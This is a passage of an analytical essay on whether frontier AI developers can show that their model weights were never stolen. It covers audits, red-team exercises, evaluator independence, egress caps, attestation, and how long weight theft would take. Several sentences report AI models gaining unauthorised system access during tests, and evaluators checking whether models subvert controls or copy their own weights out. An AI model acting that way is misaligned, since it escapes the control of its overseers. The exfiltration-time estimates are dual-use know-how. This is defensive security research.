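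Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates for their commercial services. Customers want these mainly as assurance about their own data. A SOC 2 auditor judges a company's controls against its commitments to customers, which rarely cover theft of the company's own property, such as model weights. The same access controls and logs often protect both customer data and weights, so the reports are some evidence about the security of the weights, but a reader would have to see the full description in the report to know how much.

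### A clean audit and a missing copy

Suppose the developer with 240 access grants wants a Type II report for the calendar year. Its system description lists two storage accounts that hold the weights. As above, the control requires that a manager approve each request and that access expire after 24 hours. The auditor samples 25 grants from the records of those two accounts and finds an approval and an expiry for each. The storage team confirms the procedure in interviews, so the control passes.

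In February, however, an engineer with approval had copied the weights to a rented research cluster to run a benchmark over a weekend. When the benchmark finished, the engineer moved on to other work and left the two-terabyte file in a folder that everyone on the project could open with a shared password. In May, someone who had stolen that password downloaded the file.

The auditor applied the control correctly. The February grant is in the list, and if it was in the sample, it passed, because a manager approved it and it expired on time. The audit missed the shared folder because the auditor got the list of storage locations from the developer, which had forgotten this one.

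Auditors know that checking each entry on a company's list tests whether the listed items are in order, not whether the list is complete. To test completeness here, an auditor would have to start from the records of the training run, which show when the software first saved the weights, and trace every later copy. That would have led to the research cluster. It would also take far more work than looking at 25 tickets, and it would still miss a copy that someone made without leaving a record.

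Developers do overlook systems that they don't run themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had reached the internet because an evaluation environment run by a third party was misconfigured, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cyber safeguards for the tests. These incidents were not thefts of weights, but an auditor who examined only Anthropic's own systems could easily have missed the misconfiguration.

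### How far a clean report should move an estimate

A clean Type II report is fairly good evidence that the listed controls were running. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they were. If the auditor would issue a clean report 95 per cent of the time when the controls were running, and 30 per cent of the time when they weren't, a clean report raises the reader's estimate to about 88 per cent.

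Now suppose the same reader gives a 10 per cent chance that someone stole the weights during the year without anyone noticing. The report would be clean perhaps 90 per cent of the time if there had been no theft. It would be clean nearly as often, say 80 per cent of the time, if there *had* been one, since a thief with a stolen password or an unknown software flaw leaves the approvals and expiry dates in good order. The chance of a theft then falls to

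$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.09$$

These figures are illustrative, but the difference between the two results doesn't depend on their exact values. The auditor looks for failures of paperwork and procedure. These are good evidence of whether staff follow the rules, but most ways of stealing weights don't cause them.

SOC 2 reports must describe certain security incidents, but only those the company has identified, so the requirement doesn't cover a theft that nobody noticed. An auditor could find such a theft only by looking for it, for example by searching a year of network records for large unexplained transfers. Such a search is closer to a forensic investigation than to an ordinary audit.

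An audit better supports the claim that the weights will not be stolen in the future than the claim that they have not been stolen already. A developer whose controls work all year is harder to steal from than one whose controls exist only in a policy, at least for the attackers those controls can stop. The audit report can also reveal a weakness in time for the developer to fix it.

### Independence, access, pay and secrecy

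All of this assumes that the auditor wants to find problems and is free to report them. In an ordinary security audit, the company chooses the auditor, pays them and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, but professional rules, regulators and the threat of lawsuits restrain them. Frontier AI has few such restraints so far. Most of the evidence about the difficulties outsiders face at frontier AI companies comes from evaluators who study the models' behaviour, but a security auditor would face much the same ones.

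Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. A commercial auditor can't live on donations as a nonprofit can. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developers.

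An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. This is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker objection to using its findings, because METR disclosed the ties and readers can allow for them.

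Access matters more for security than for most subjects. The person most likely to know about the forgotten copy on the research cluster, for example, is an engineer whom the developer would have no reason to put forward for interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an assessor at OpenAI from the research group Apollo Research must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. No assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A security auditor working on the same terms would hear mostly from people who know the official procedure.

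Secrecy is harder to resolve because a full account of how a company protects its weights, and where the protection fails, would help a thief. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest some partial solutions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the company's August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Under the later terms, Anthropic has no veto. It can still remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may tell readers that it has done so. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators could also disclose whether their findings depended heavily on the missing material.

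That right proved useful in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A developer would probably redact even more from an audit of its weight security. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another arrangement, in which OpenAI can request redactions from the public report but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. The public still couldn't check the redacted details, but at least one body outside management would have read them.

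An auditor who learns a developer's weaknesses also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near misses. A firm that audited all three leading developers would hold notes on the weaknesses of each, and might have less money for security than any of them.

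### Proposals for deeper audits

The most prominent proposal for better security audits comes from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which discloses at length a conflict of interest of its own. The paper draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, and on a workshop held to rank what the field should do. "Develop assessment and auditing protocols for AI companies and systems" came seventh for importance. This would involve building methods and tools with which an outsider could systematically verify a developer's security, instead of adapting audits made for other businesses.

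Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits to frontier developers. Two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. According to the paper's disclosure, Irregular could profit if people adopt the recommendations, which include auditing protocols and specifications for red-team exercises. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, so they could have influenced the study before any ranking took place. RAND gave the independent peer reviewers this disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured the parties with conflicts of interest.

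The recommendation is sensible regardless of who benefits, because the weaknesses of ordinary audits are easy to see without Irregular's help. The conflict of interest matters more for the details, since a firm that sells audits benefits from frequent audits and from protocols that its own staff can carry out. It may also prefer not to discuss how little a clean result can show about past theft.

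Governments have so far asked for less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor can at least check whether a developer follows its own framework. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged, in Anthropic's summary, to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a developer could keep that pledge by having evaluators study its models, without letting anyone inspect how it stores the weights.

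To support the claim that no weights have been stolen, an audit would have to go further than a standard one. The auditor would build the inventory of copies from training and transfer records, include the cloud companies and outside evaluators that hold weights, and search old logs for signs of theft as well as missing approvals. The audit would span the whole period the claim covers, and its report would specify which attackers the controls should stop. An attack exercise could then test whether the controls stop those attackers.

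No frontier developer appears to have published a full audit of this kind, or even the detailed results of an ordinary audit of its weight security. The public knows RAND's assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI only from press reports. NCC Group's review of Amazon's servers is public, but it covers the supplier's design, not how any developer uses the servers.

### What the embedded evaluators examine

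The outsiders with the best access now work inside the companies. None of the remits that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for them includes checking whether someone could steal the weights or already has.

OpenAI announced four groups of assessors in November 2026, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and probably test its monitors, while Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, according to plans quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Some of this work might catch a model that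 tried to copy its own weights out of the company, but it would not catch theft of the weights by an employee or a foreign intelligence agency.

Accenture's task at Anthropic is to evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. METR has the broadest role, and six of its staff have company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic's chief executive described the job of embedded evaluators as verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Weight security is one of those commitments, so METR could in principle examine it, but its published work at Anthropic has so far concerned misalignment and the automation of research.

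The misalignment section of Anthropic's report, which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed for METR, has an appendix with a passage on model weight security. The passage takes up less than a page in the published version. The reviewers relied solely on the company's written report and had no access to the systems that the passage describes.

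## What penetration tests and red-team exercises can show

Paying people to try to steal a developer's weights is a more direct way to learn whether someone could. Several kinds of exercise do this, but most do not show whether the developer would notice a theft.

### Kinds of attack exercise

In a *penetration test*, a company gives testers a list of systems and a limited time, often a week or two, to find weaknesses in them. The testers might examine the web service that customers use to reach the model and report that one component needs an update. They don't look at the research cluster unless it is on the list. A good result shows that capable testers found no serious flaw in the listed systems in the time they had.

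In a goal-based *red-team exercise*, the company sets a target, in this case the model weights, and lets the red team choose how to reach it. The red team might start with a phishing email to a junior engineer, move on to the storage team's machines, and finish at a forgotten backup. A careful company would put a decoy file of the same size beside the real one, so that the red team never has to copy the actual weights.

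A company can run the same exercise without warning its defenders. A few senior people know about it and can stop it if it threatens to do damage, but the security staff have to treat whatever they see as real. If staff expect testers, they watch more closely than usual, and they may also ignore a strange login because they assume the testers caused it. Therefore, only an unannounced exercise measures detection as well as prevention.

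| Exercise | What the team attempts | Who knows | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | To find weaknesses in listed systems | Usually the security staff | Prevention, in those systems |
| Goal-based red-team exercise | To reach a prize by any permitted route | Often the security staff | Prevention, across the company |
| Unannounced red-team exercise | The same | A few senior people | Prevention and detection |

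Penetration tests and red-team exercises are not searches for an earlier theft, although a team that moves through a network for months may come across traces of a real intruder.

### What happened when CISA attacked

No frontier developer appears to have published the results of an exercise in which a team tried to steal its weights. The best public accounts of red-team exercises at other organisations come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and tests other organisations at their request.

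CISA (2023) describes a three-month red-team exercise in 2022 against a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The organisation already commissioned regular penetration tests and acted on the findings, which had improved its external security. The team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, so it tricked employees by email and used their machines to gain control of workstations at several sites.

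The team aimed to reach two sensitive business systems but reached neither. A request for a second login code stopped it at one, and it ran out of time to carry out a workable plan for the other. Nobody at the organisation noticed the team during the exercise, so that result alone would make the defences seem stronger than they were.

CISA's team then tried to get caught by carrying out 13 conspicuous actions, each of which should have provoked a response. Ten drew no reported reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. A two-terabyte weights file is 2,000 times as large and ought to be easier to spot, but the organisation's years of penetration tests had evidently done little to show whether anyone was monitoring the network.

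The following year, a CISA team attacked a large federal civilian agency without notice, imitating a foreign state's hackers. The team took full control of the agency's Windows network and from there broke into a partner organisation. After five months, the team told the agency's security centre about the attack. The centre had not asked CISA about any suspicious activity and did not appear to be investigating. A bug in the team's software had produced eight gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, which the agency's tools did not flag as unusual.

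Both software and staff noticed signs of the intrusion. Security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, but the staff did not always review its alerts. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour without telling the security centre. The team watched them search and moved its foothold. For the detection premise to hold, an observation of something odd has to reach a person who can act on it.

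Several other findings apply to an AI developer almost unchanged:

- The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the team's first weeks could have vanished before CISA came forward. A developer with the same policy could not investigate a theft from last winter.
- The defenders had learned to catch their own internal red team, and nearly all their detection methods failed against a team that worked differently. A developer that hires the same testers every year may be measuring how well its staff know those testers.
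- CISA says that ordinary assessments rarely cover routes through partner organisations, because of who owns the networks and what the contracts allow. Frontier developers keep weights in other companies' data centres, so an exercise that stops at the developer's own network leaves out some of the machines that matter most.

Defenders did better in a third exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, but only after CISA helped them. The red team tried to trick 13 employees at another infrastructure organisation and failed. It then got in through a hidden access program on a web server, apparently left over from an earlier outside security assessment. CISA considered the program so dangerous that it reported it immediately. The defenders began searching for intruders, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks reduced the team's access to four machines.

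The team still reached some of its targets, though it never found a path to the network that ran the industrial equipment. Eventually the organisers told the defenders to stop blocking the team so that the exercise could continue. The exercise shows that the staff could defend well for weeks once a report had told them where to look. A thief would not have sent that report, so the exercise doesn't show how long the staff would have taken to notice an intrusion by themselves.

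These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and CISA may have published them because they were instructive. None of the organisations was an AI company. But in its advisory on the third exercise, CISA also comments on its exercises in general, including those it hasn't published. It writes that its teams commonly gain access to the central system that controls logins, and that defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively are rare. A developer that claims a high detection probability should have to show why it is one of the exceptions.

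### Mythos and the classified systems

In WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story, an unnamed US official says that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used its AI model Mythos to test highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

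Senator Mark Warner had given a more dramatic account at a hearing on 11 June, saying that Mythos needed only hours to break into nearly every classified system the government has. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, as the source of this claim. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody has claimed a real compromise.

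The official confirmed only that Mythos had found flaws, whereas Warner's words imply that it used them to break in. That is a large difference, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to reach it, exploit it, locate the valuable data and get the data out. Neither account covers how many systems were tested, what access Mythos had at the start, or whether any defenders were watching for it.

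The official's version is safer to rely on, and it is still informative. The US government protects its classified systems far more strictly than most companies protect anything, yet those systems contained flaws that a model could find in hours. It would be surprising if the systems that hold frontier weights contained none. The Mythos test gives no way to estimate how many flaws in those systems would lead a thief to the weights.

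### What follows when every attempt fails

If a developer commissions ten attempts to steal its weights and all ten fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be fairly high, even though its managers may feel that the weights are safe.

Call that chance *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

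$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

The bound is higher than a best guess would be. Someone who started out thinking every success rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 3 per cent after 30 failures. But a safety case also has to allow for bad luck, and real attackers try more than once. Thirty failed tests in a row don't rule out a success rate of 9.5 per cent. At that rate, if attackers as good as the testers made 20 independent attempts, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

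A developer is also unlikely to get thirty attempts. Thirty exercises as long as CISA's would take seven and a half years if run one after another, and the developer would have rebuilt most of its systems by then. Shorter exercises are cheaper, but they give the team less time to find a way in.

Independence is harder still to achieve. Suppose five teams make six attempts each, and each team uses the same tools and methods every time. If a team that fails once will fail all six times, the developer has five independent results instead of 30, and the bound rises from 9.5 per cent to 45 per cent. Different teams with different methods therefore provide more evidence than repeated tests by the same contractor.

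The same formula applies to detection. If a team copies the decoy file in ten unannounced exercises and the staff catch it every time, their chance of missing a similar theft could still be as high as 26 per cent.

### Attackers the bound leaves out

The calculation holds only if the next attacker resembles the testers. Thirty failed attempts by a commercial security firm put an upper limit on how often similar firms, and criminals of similar skill, could be expected to succeed under the same conditions. They put no such limit on a foreign intelligence agency, which may be far more skilled.

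Testers and real attackers differ partly in skill, but much of the difference comes from the law. A tester can send an engineer a misleading email but can't offer a real bribe for betraying the company or threaten the engineer's family. Nor can a tester tamper with network equipment at a factory whose owner never agreed to the exercise, or break into a cloud company with only the developer's permission. An exercise that leaves out human intelligence and the supply chain misses eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors.

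A developer can imitate some of these attacks. For example, it can give testers an engineer's badge and login and see how far they get. This test shows how much damage a bribed engineer could do, but not how many engineers would accept a bribe.

Red-team exercises are also limited by time, while the most capable states can spend years on one operation. CISA's 2022 team had three months and still had a plan it thought would work when they ended. A state would have carried on with that plan, and could also have placed someone in a job at the company and waited two years for that person to earn access.

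Testers, unlike thieves, also have to avoid crashing the servers that customers use, and they may report a dangerous flaw before they finish exploiting it, as CISA did. All these limits make a real attack more likely to succeed than a test by equally skilled people.

### Why a break-in counts for more than a failure

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer could stop a leading state's hackers. A commercial team, less capable than those hackers, then tries to take the weights. If the developer could stop the state's hackers, the team has perhaps a 2 per cent chance of success. If it could not, the team might still have only a 20 per cent chance, because defences too weak to stop a state can be strong enough to stop a contractor.

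If the team fails, the reader should become slightly more confident:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.55$$

If it succeeds, the reader should largely abandon the claim:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.09$$

The figures are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever the testers are weaker than the attackers the claim is about. A stronger attacker can almost certainly do anything the testers can, and a state would get past many defenses that stop them. The testers' failure to break in is stronger evidence when the claim is about attackers at their level.

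If testers reach the weights, they have shown that a route was open on the day of the test, but not that anyone has stolen the weights. The developer then has to find out how long the route had been open. If the testers used a flaw that was two years old, other people could have used it at any time in those two years. Repairing the flaw supports the claim that nobody will steal the weights in future, but the claim that nobody has already stolen them now depends on two years of logs. If the developer's staff also failed to notice the testers, the fact that they have never reported a theft is no longer strong evidence that none happened.

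A test in which the team fails to reach the weights is a poor basis for claiming that no one has stolen them, but it can rule out that an ordinary criminal group could easily break in. The testers' notes are often more useful than the result because they list weaknesses that the team found but had no time to exploit.

### A proposal for harder tests

In a 2026 agenda published by RAND and Irregular, Gekker and colleagues propose detailed specifications for "top-tier" red-teaming of AI companies. Experts ranked the idea second for cost-effectiveness among the priorities they considered, though Irregular stands to profit from it.

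The proposal responds to a gap in commercial red-teaming. Developers can already buy exercises that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully imitate OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Companies also tend to underfund their red teams, forbid too many kinds of attack and leave the weaknesses found unfixed, so the exercises create false confidence.

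For each class of attacker, the specifications would state how many people the team needs, what expertise they need, how long they should work and what they may do. For the higher classes, permitted actions would include running malicious code, deceiving staff, testing physical security and carrying out real or simulated human-intelligence operations. The specifications would also say when the team should work without the security staff's knowledge. After the exercise, the developer would have a deadline for repairs, for example two weeks for an urgent flaw and four weeks for a high-priority one, and the team would return to check them.

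OC5 skill is scarce, so the developer would give the team a head start, such as an insider's login, entry to the building, a full description of the systems, or the network access that an unknown software flaw would provide. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets ordinary experts test the inner defences without first having to gain access in ways that only a state can.

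Giving a red team a foothold at the start also means that the result covers only the rest of the attack. Suppose that teams reach the weights from that foothold in three exercises out of ten, and that a state would have a 50 per cent chance of gaining the same foothold. The state's chance of reaching the weights is then about 15 per cent, if the teams are as good as the state from that point on. The teams are probably not as good, so 15 per cent is likely to be too low. The developer also has to justify the 50 per cent from other evidence, because the exercise assumed the foothold instead of testing whether the team could gain it.

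A red team's failure is much better evidence of security if the team started with inside access. If a team with an engineer's login and a map of the network spends six months trying to copy a decoy file and can't, the developer has learned something about its inner defences that no ordinary penetration test could have shown. However, testers with this much access become targets themselves, as auditors do.

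Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that detailed specifications may put companies off, but vague ones would let a company run a cheap exercise and claim that it had complied. Their proposal also lists what future specifications should contain without giving the numbers of people, months or dollars. Until someone supplies those numbers, each developer and its contractor will decide what it means to pass a "state-level" red-team exercise.

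### How AI tools age a test

A test result applies to the systems as they were on the day of the test and to attackers with the tools available then. Both change, and attackers' tools now change quickly. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* that AI would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes their further warning that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

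CISA's teams carried out its published exercises in 2024 or earlier. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency received full access to Mythos Preview only in about the second week of June 2026. With that model, the same teams could presumably search more code and try more routes in the same three months. An organisation that held them off in 2022 might not do so again.

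If testers failed to break in last year, that is therefore weak evidence about this year's attackers, even if the developer's systems haven't changed. If a moderately skilled person can now use an AI model to do what took a specialist team in 2025, the old result may no longer hold even for the class of attacker that the testers represented. A successful break-in remains useful evidence for longer, because although the developer may have closed that route, attackers will still know how to use similar ones.

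AI can also make testing cheaper. A developer could have a model attack its systems every night, then fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone else does. That should improve the defences, but the zero-success formula can't be applied directly to the results. Counting a thousand failed runs by one model as a thousand independent attempts would give a bound of 0.3 per cent, but the runs share the same blind spots. If the model never considers bribing the night guard, for example, none of the runs will test that route.

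An old test can still be some evidence about whether the weights have already been stolen, even when it no longer helps predict future theft. If a team using the best tools available in 2025 failed to reach the weights, that is modest evidence that similar attackers would have failed that year. New AI tools can later weaken that evidence. If an AI model today finds a way to the weights through a flaw that has been in the software since 2021, the 2025 testers missed it, and a state with more people and patience may have found it.

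## Limiting and monitoring the routes by which weights can leave

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out, and it is hard to move terabytes out of a data centre without leaving a record. If a developer knows every route out, limits how much data each can carry and keeps the records, it has evidence, which neither an audit nor a failed break-in provides, that no more than a certain amount of data has left the machines that hold the weights.

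### Five routes and their records

| Route | Record it normally leaves | How a copy could leave without one |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The amount each machine sent, when, and to what address | The traffic resembles ordinary answers to customers, or crosses equipment that nobody monitors |
| Removable media | Door logs, and alerts when someone plugs in a drive | Someone pulls a disk out of a machine, or uses one where the alerts are off |
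| Backups | Inventories of backups, and access logs for the storage | Staff have forgotten an old backup |
| Partner sites | The partner's own network and access logs | The partner doesn't share its logs, or its own staff are the thieves |
| Authorised insiders | Requests for access, approvals, commands | The theft looks like the insider's normal work |

The last route overlaps with the others, because an insider still has to use a network, a drive or a backup. But the insider's access looks legitimate, so only the later movement of the data could reveal the theft.

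Network monitoring can't detect someone carrying the weights out of the building on a two-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. RAND therefore recommends monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on all digital devices near the weights at SL4.

The developer has the least control over partner sites. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic says partners must have controls equivalent to its own. The published examples of these controls include audit logs, integrity checks and access approval, but not limits on outgoing data.

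### Fewer copies and fewer people

If researchers can copy the weights whenever they like, the logs will show hundreds of large transfers, and a theft will look like any other. At SL3, RAND calls for a small number of centrally managed copies, and a senior executive, such as the head of security, must be among those who approve each new one. The developer can then assert that every copy is in one of a few known places and that it knows who has opened each. A reader has to trust that the developer's list of copies is complete, and an auditor can easily fail to check this.

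RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. At most 20 could copy them, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own programs on them but take out only a little data. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

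Most staff don't need to read the weights file, because they can send inputs to a program that runs the model and get its answers back. RAND warns that the security team has to review these programs carefully, because one that returns a single weight on request can return all of them if someone asks often enough.

An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic can therefore assert that nobody could have opened the weights through this system with one stolen account. A reader has to trust that the second person really considers each request, that one intruder doesn't control both people's computers, and that there is no way around the system. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls"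 among the work it still had to do.

### Encryption during use, attestation and weight modules

Approval rules do little against someone who already controls the server running the model. Developers encrypt weights on disk and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. With *confidential computing*, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read.

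The developer also needs to know that the chip is genuine and is running the right program. *Attestation* provides this in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with that key.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
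4. If both are right, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The developer can then assert that readable weights have existed only inside genuine chips running approved code. This is true only if the chip's maker is honest and competent, its secret key stays secret, and the approved code doesn't leak the weights itself.

Current chips don't fully meet these conditions. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, find that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the same machine. They add that makers of commercial AI chips don't aim to defend against physical attacks. This is the weakness that worried Habryka about Anthropic's cloud partners. Current systems also can't stop someone from combining several individually approved operations into one that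 leaks data.

Even so, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among all AI security priorities. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a study of its use throughout model development as a February 2026 candidate for an ambitious security project, but the company chose two other projects in April.

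Gekker's experts ranked a tamper-proof *secure weight module* eighth. It would resemble the sealed devices that hold the internet's most sensitive secret keys and use them without releasing them. In RAND's version, the module would store the whole model, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no command for outputting the weights.

With such modules, a developer could make a much stronger claim that its weights had not been stolen. It could count the modules, inspect their seals, and assert that a thief would have had to break one open or reconstruct the weights from a huge number of the model's answers. A reader would still have to trust the module's design and manufacture, and how the weights were handled before they were loaded. RAND expected that training might have to happen outside the modules, on an isolated network. In 2024, it knew of no working module.

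### Caps on outgoing data

An egress bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. This is true whether the thief is a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence agency, but only for data that leaves through the capped connections.

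The cap on outgoing data is most useful when hardware enforces it, for example through a cable that can't carry more. Thiergart and colleagues propose such caps around "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights. The cap would prevent a theft even if no one noticed the attempt. The developer could assert that no more than a given amount of data had left an enclave since a given date. A reader would have to trust that the cap covers every connection, that nobody has raised it, and that the weights can't fit into the amount that did leave.

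For staff who run their own programs on the weights, RAND suggests an example limit of less than 1 per cent of the file's size in total per year. At SL4, it suggests a limit of 5 per cent per year for all connections together. RAND also mentions a much looser monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of up to 50 researchers. For 50 researchers, that adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

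Anthropic's 2025 report describes its caps as "preliminary" and gives no figure for them. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, but did not claim that the existing caps were already that low. It did report an immediate benefit, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

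In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports that it has built prototypes of isolated environments to see how much they would slow its work. It did not focus on matching physical security, but plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also states that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Caps are hardest to use on the servers that answer the public. If a service sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, its daily output is about three terabytes, which is more than a two-terabyte weights file. No operator could limit such a service's yearly output to a few per cent of the file's size. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate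 use.

Text compresses much better than weights do, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers before they leave and setting a lower cap on outgoing data. A developer could also limit its most capable model to answering short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which no message may leave the server unless it answers a request. A thief could still make requests and hide data in the replies, so a public service also needs some way to check the replies.

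### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long a thief would need to get the weights out of a public service by hiding them in its answers:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

- *T* is the time in days.
- *M* is the size of the model in bits.
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses the file. The paper calls it the compression ratio, but uses 1/32 for a file shrunk 32-fold.
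- *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- *N* is the number of user accounts that the thief controls.
- *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, the researchers assume that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the output. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

| What the average user receives per day | Full file | File shrunk 32-fold |
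|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Images and audio require far more data than text, so allowing them means setting a much higher cap on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that generate images and speech, so that the connection out of the language model's servers would need to carry only text.

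The time matters because a longer theft gives the defenders more chances to notice it. If *p* is the chance that they notice on any one day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

$$(1-p)^T$$

If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of detecting a theft on each day it continues, a theft that takes 160 days goes unnoticed about 20 per cent of the time. If the thief shrinks the file sixteenfold, the theft takes ten days and goes unnoticed about 90 per cent of the time. The absence of an alarm is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has taken the weights if a theft would take 160 days, but almost no evidence if it would take ten. To be as likely to catch the ten-day theft as the 160-day one, the defenders would need a daily chance of detection of about 15 per cent.

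### The file can be much smaller than it looks

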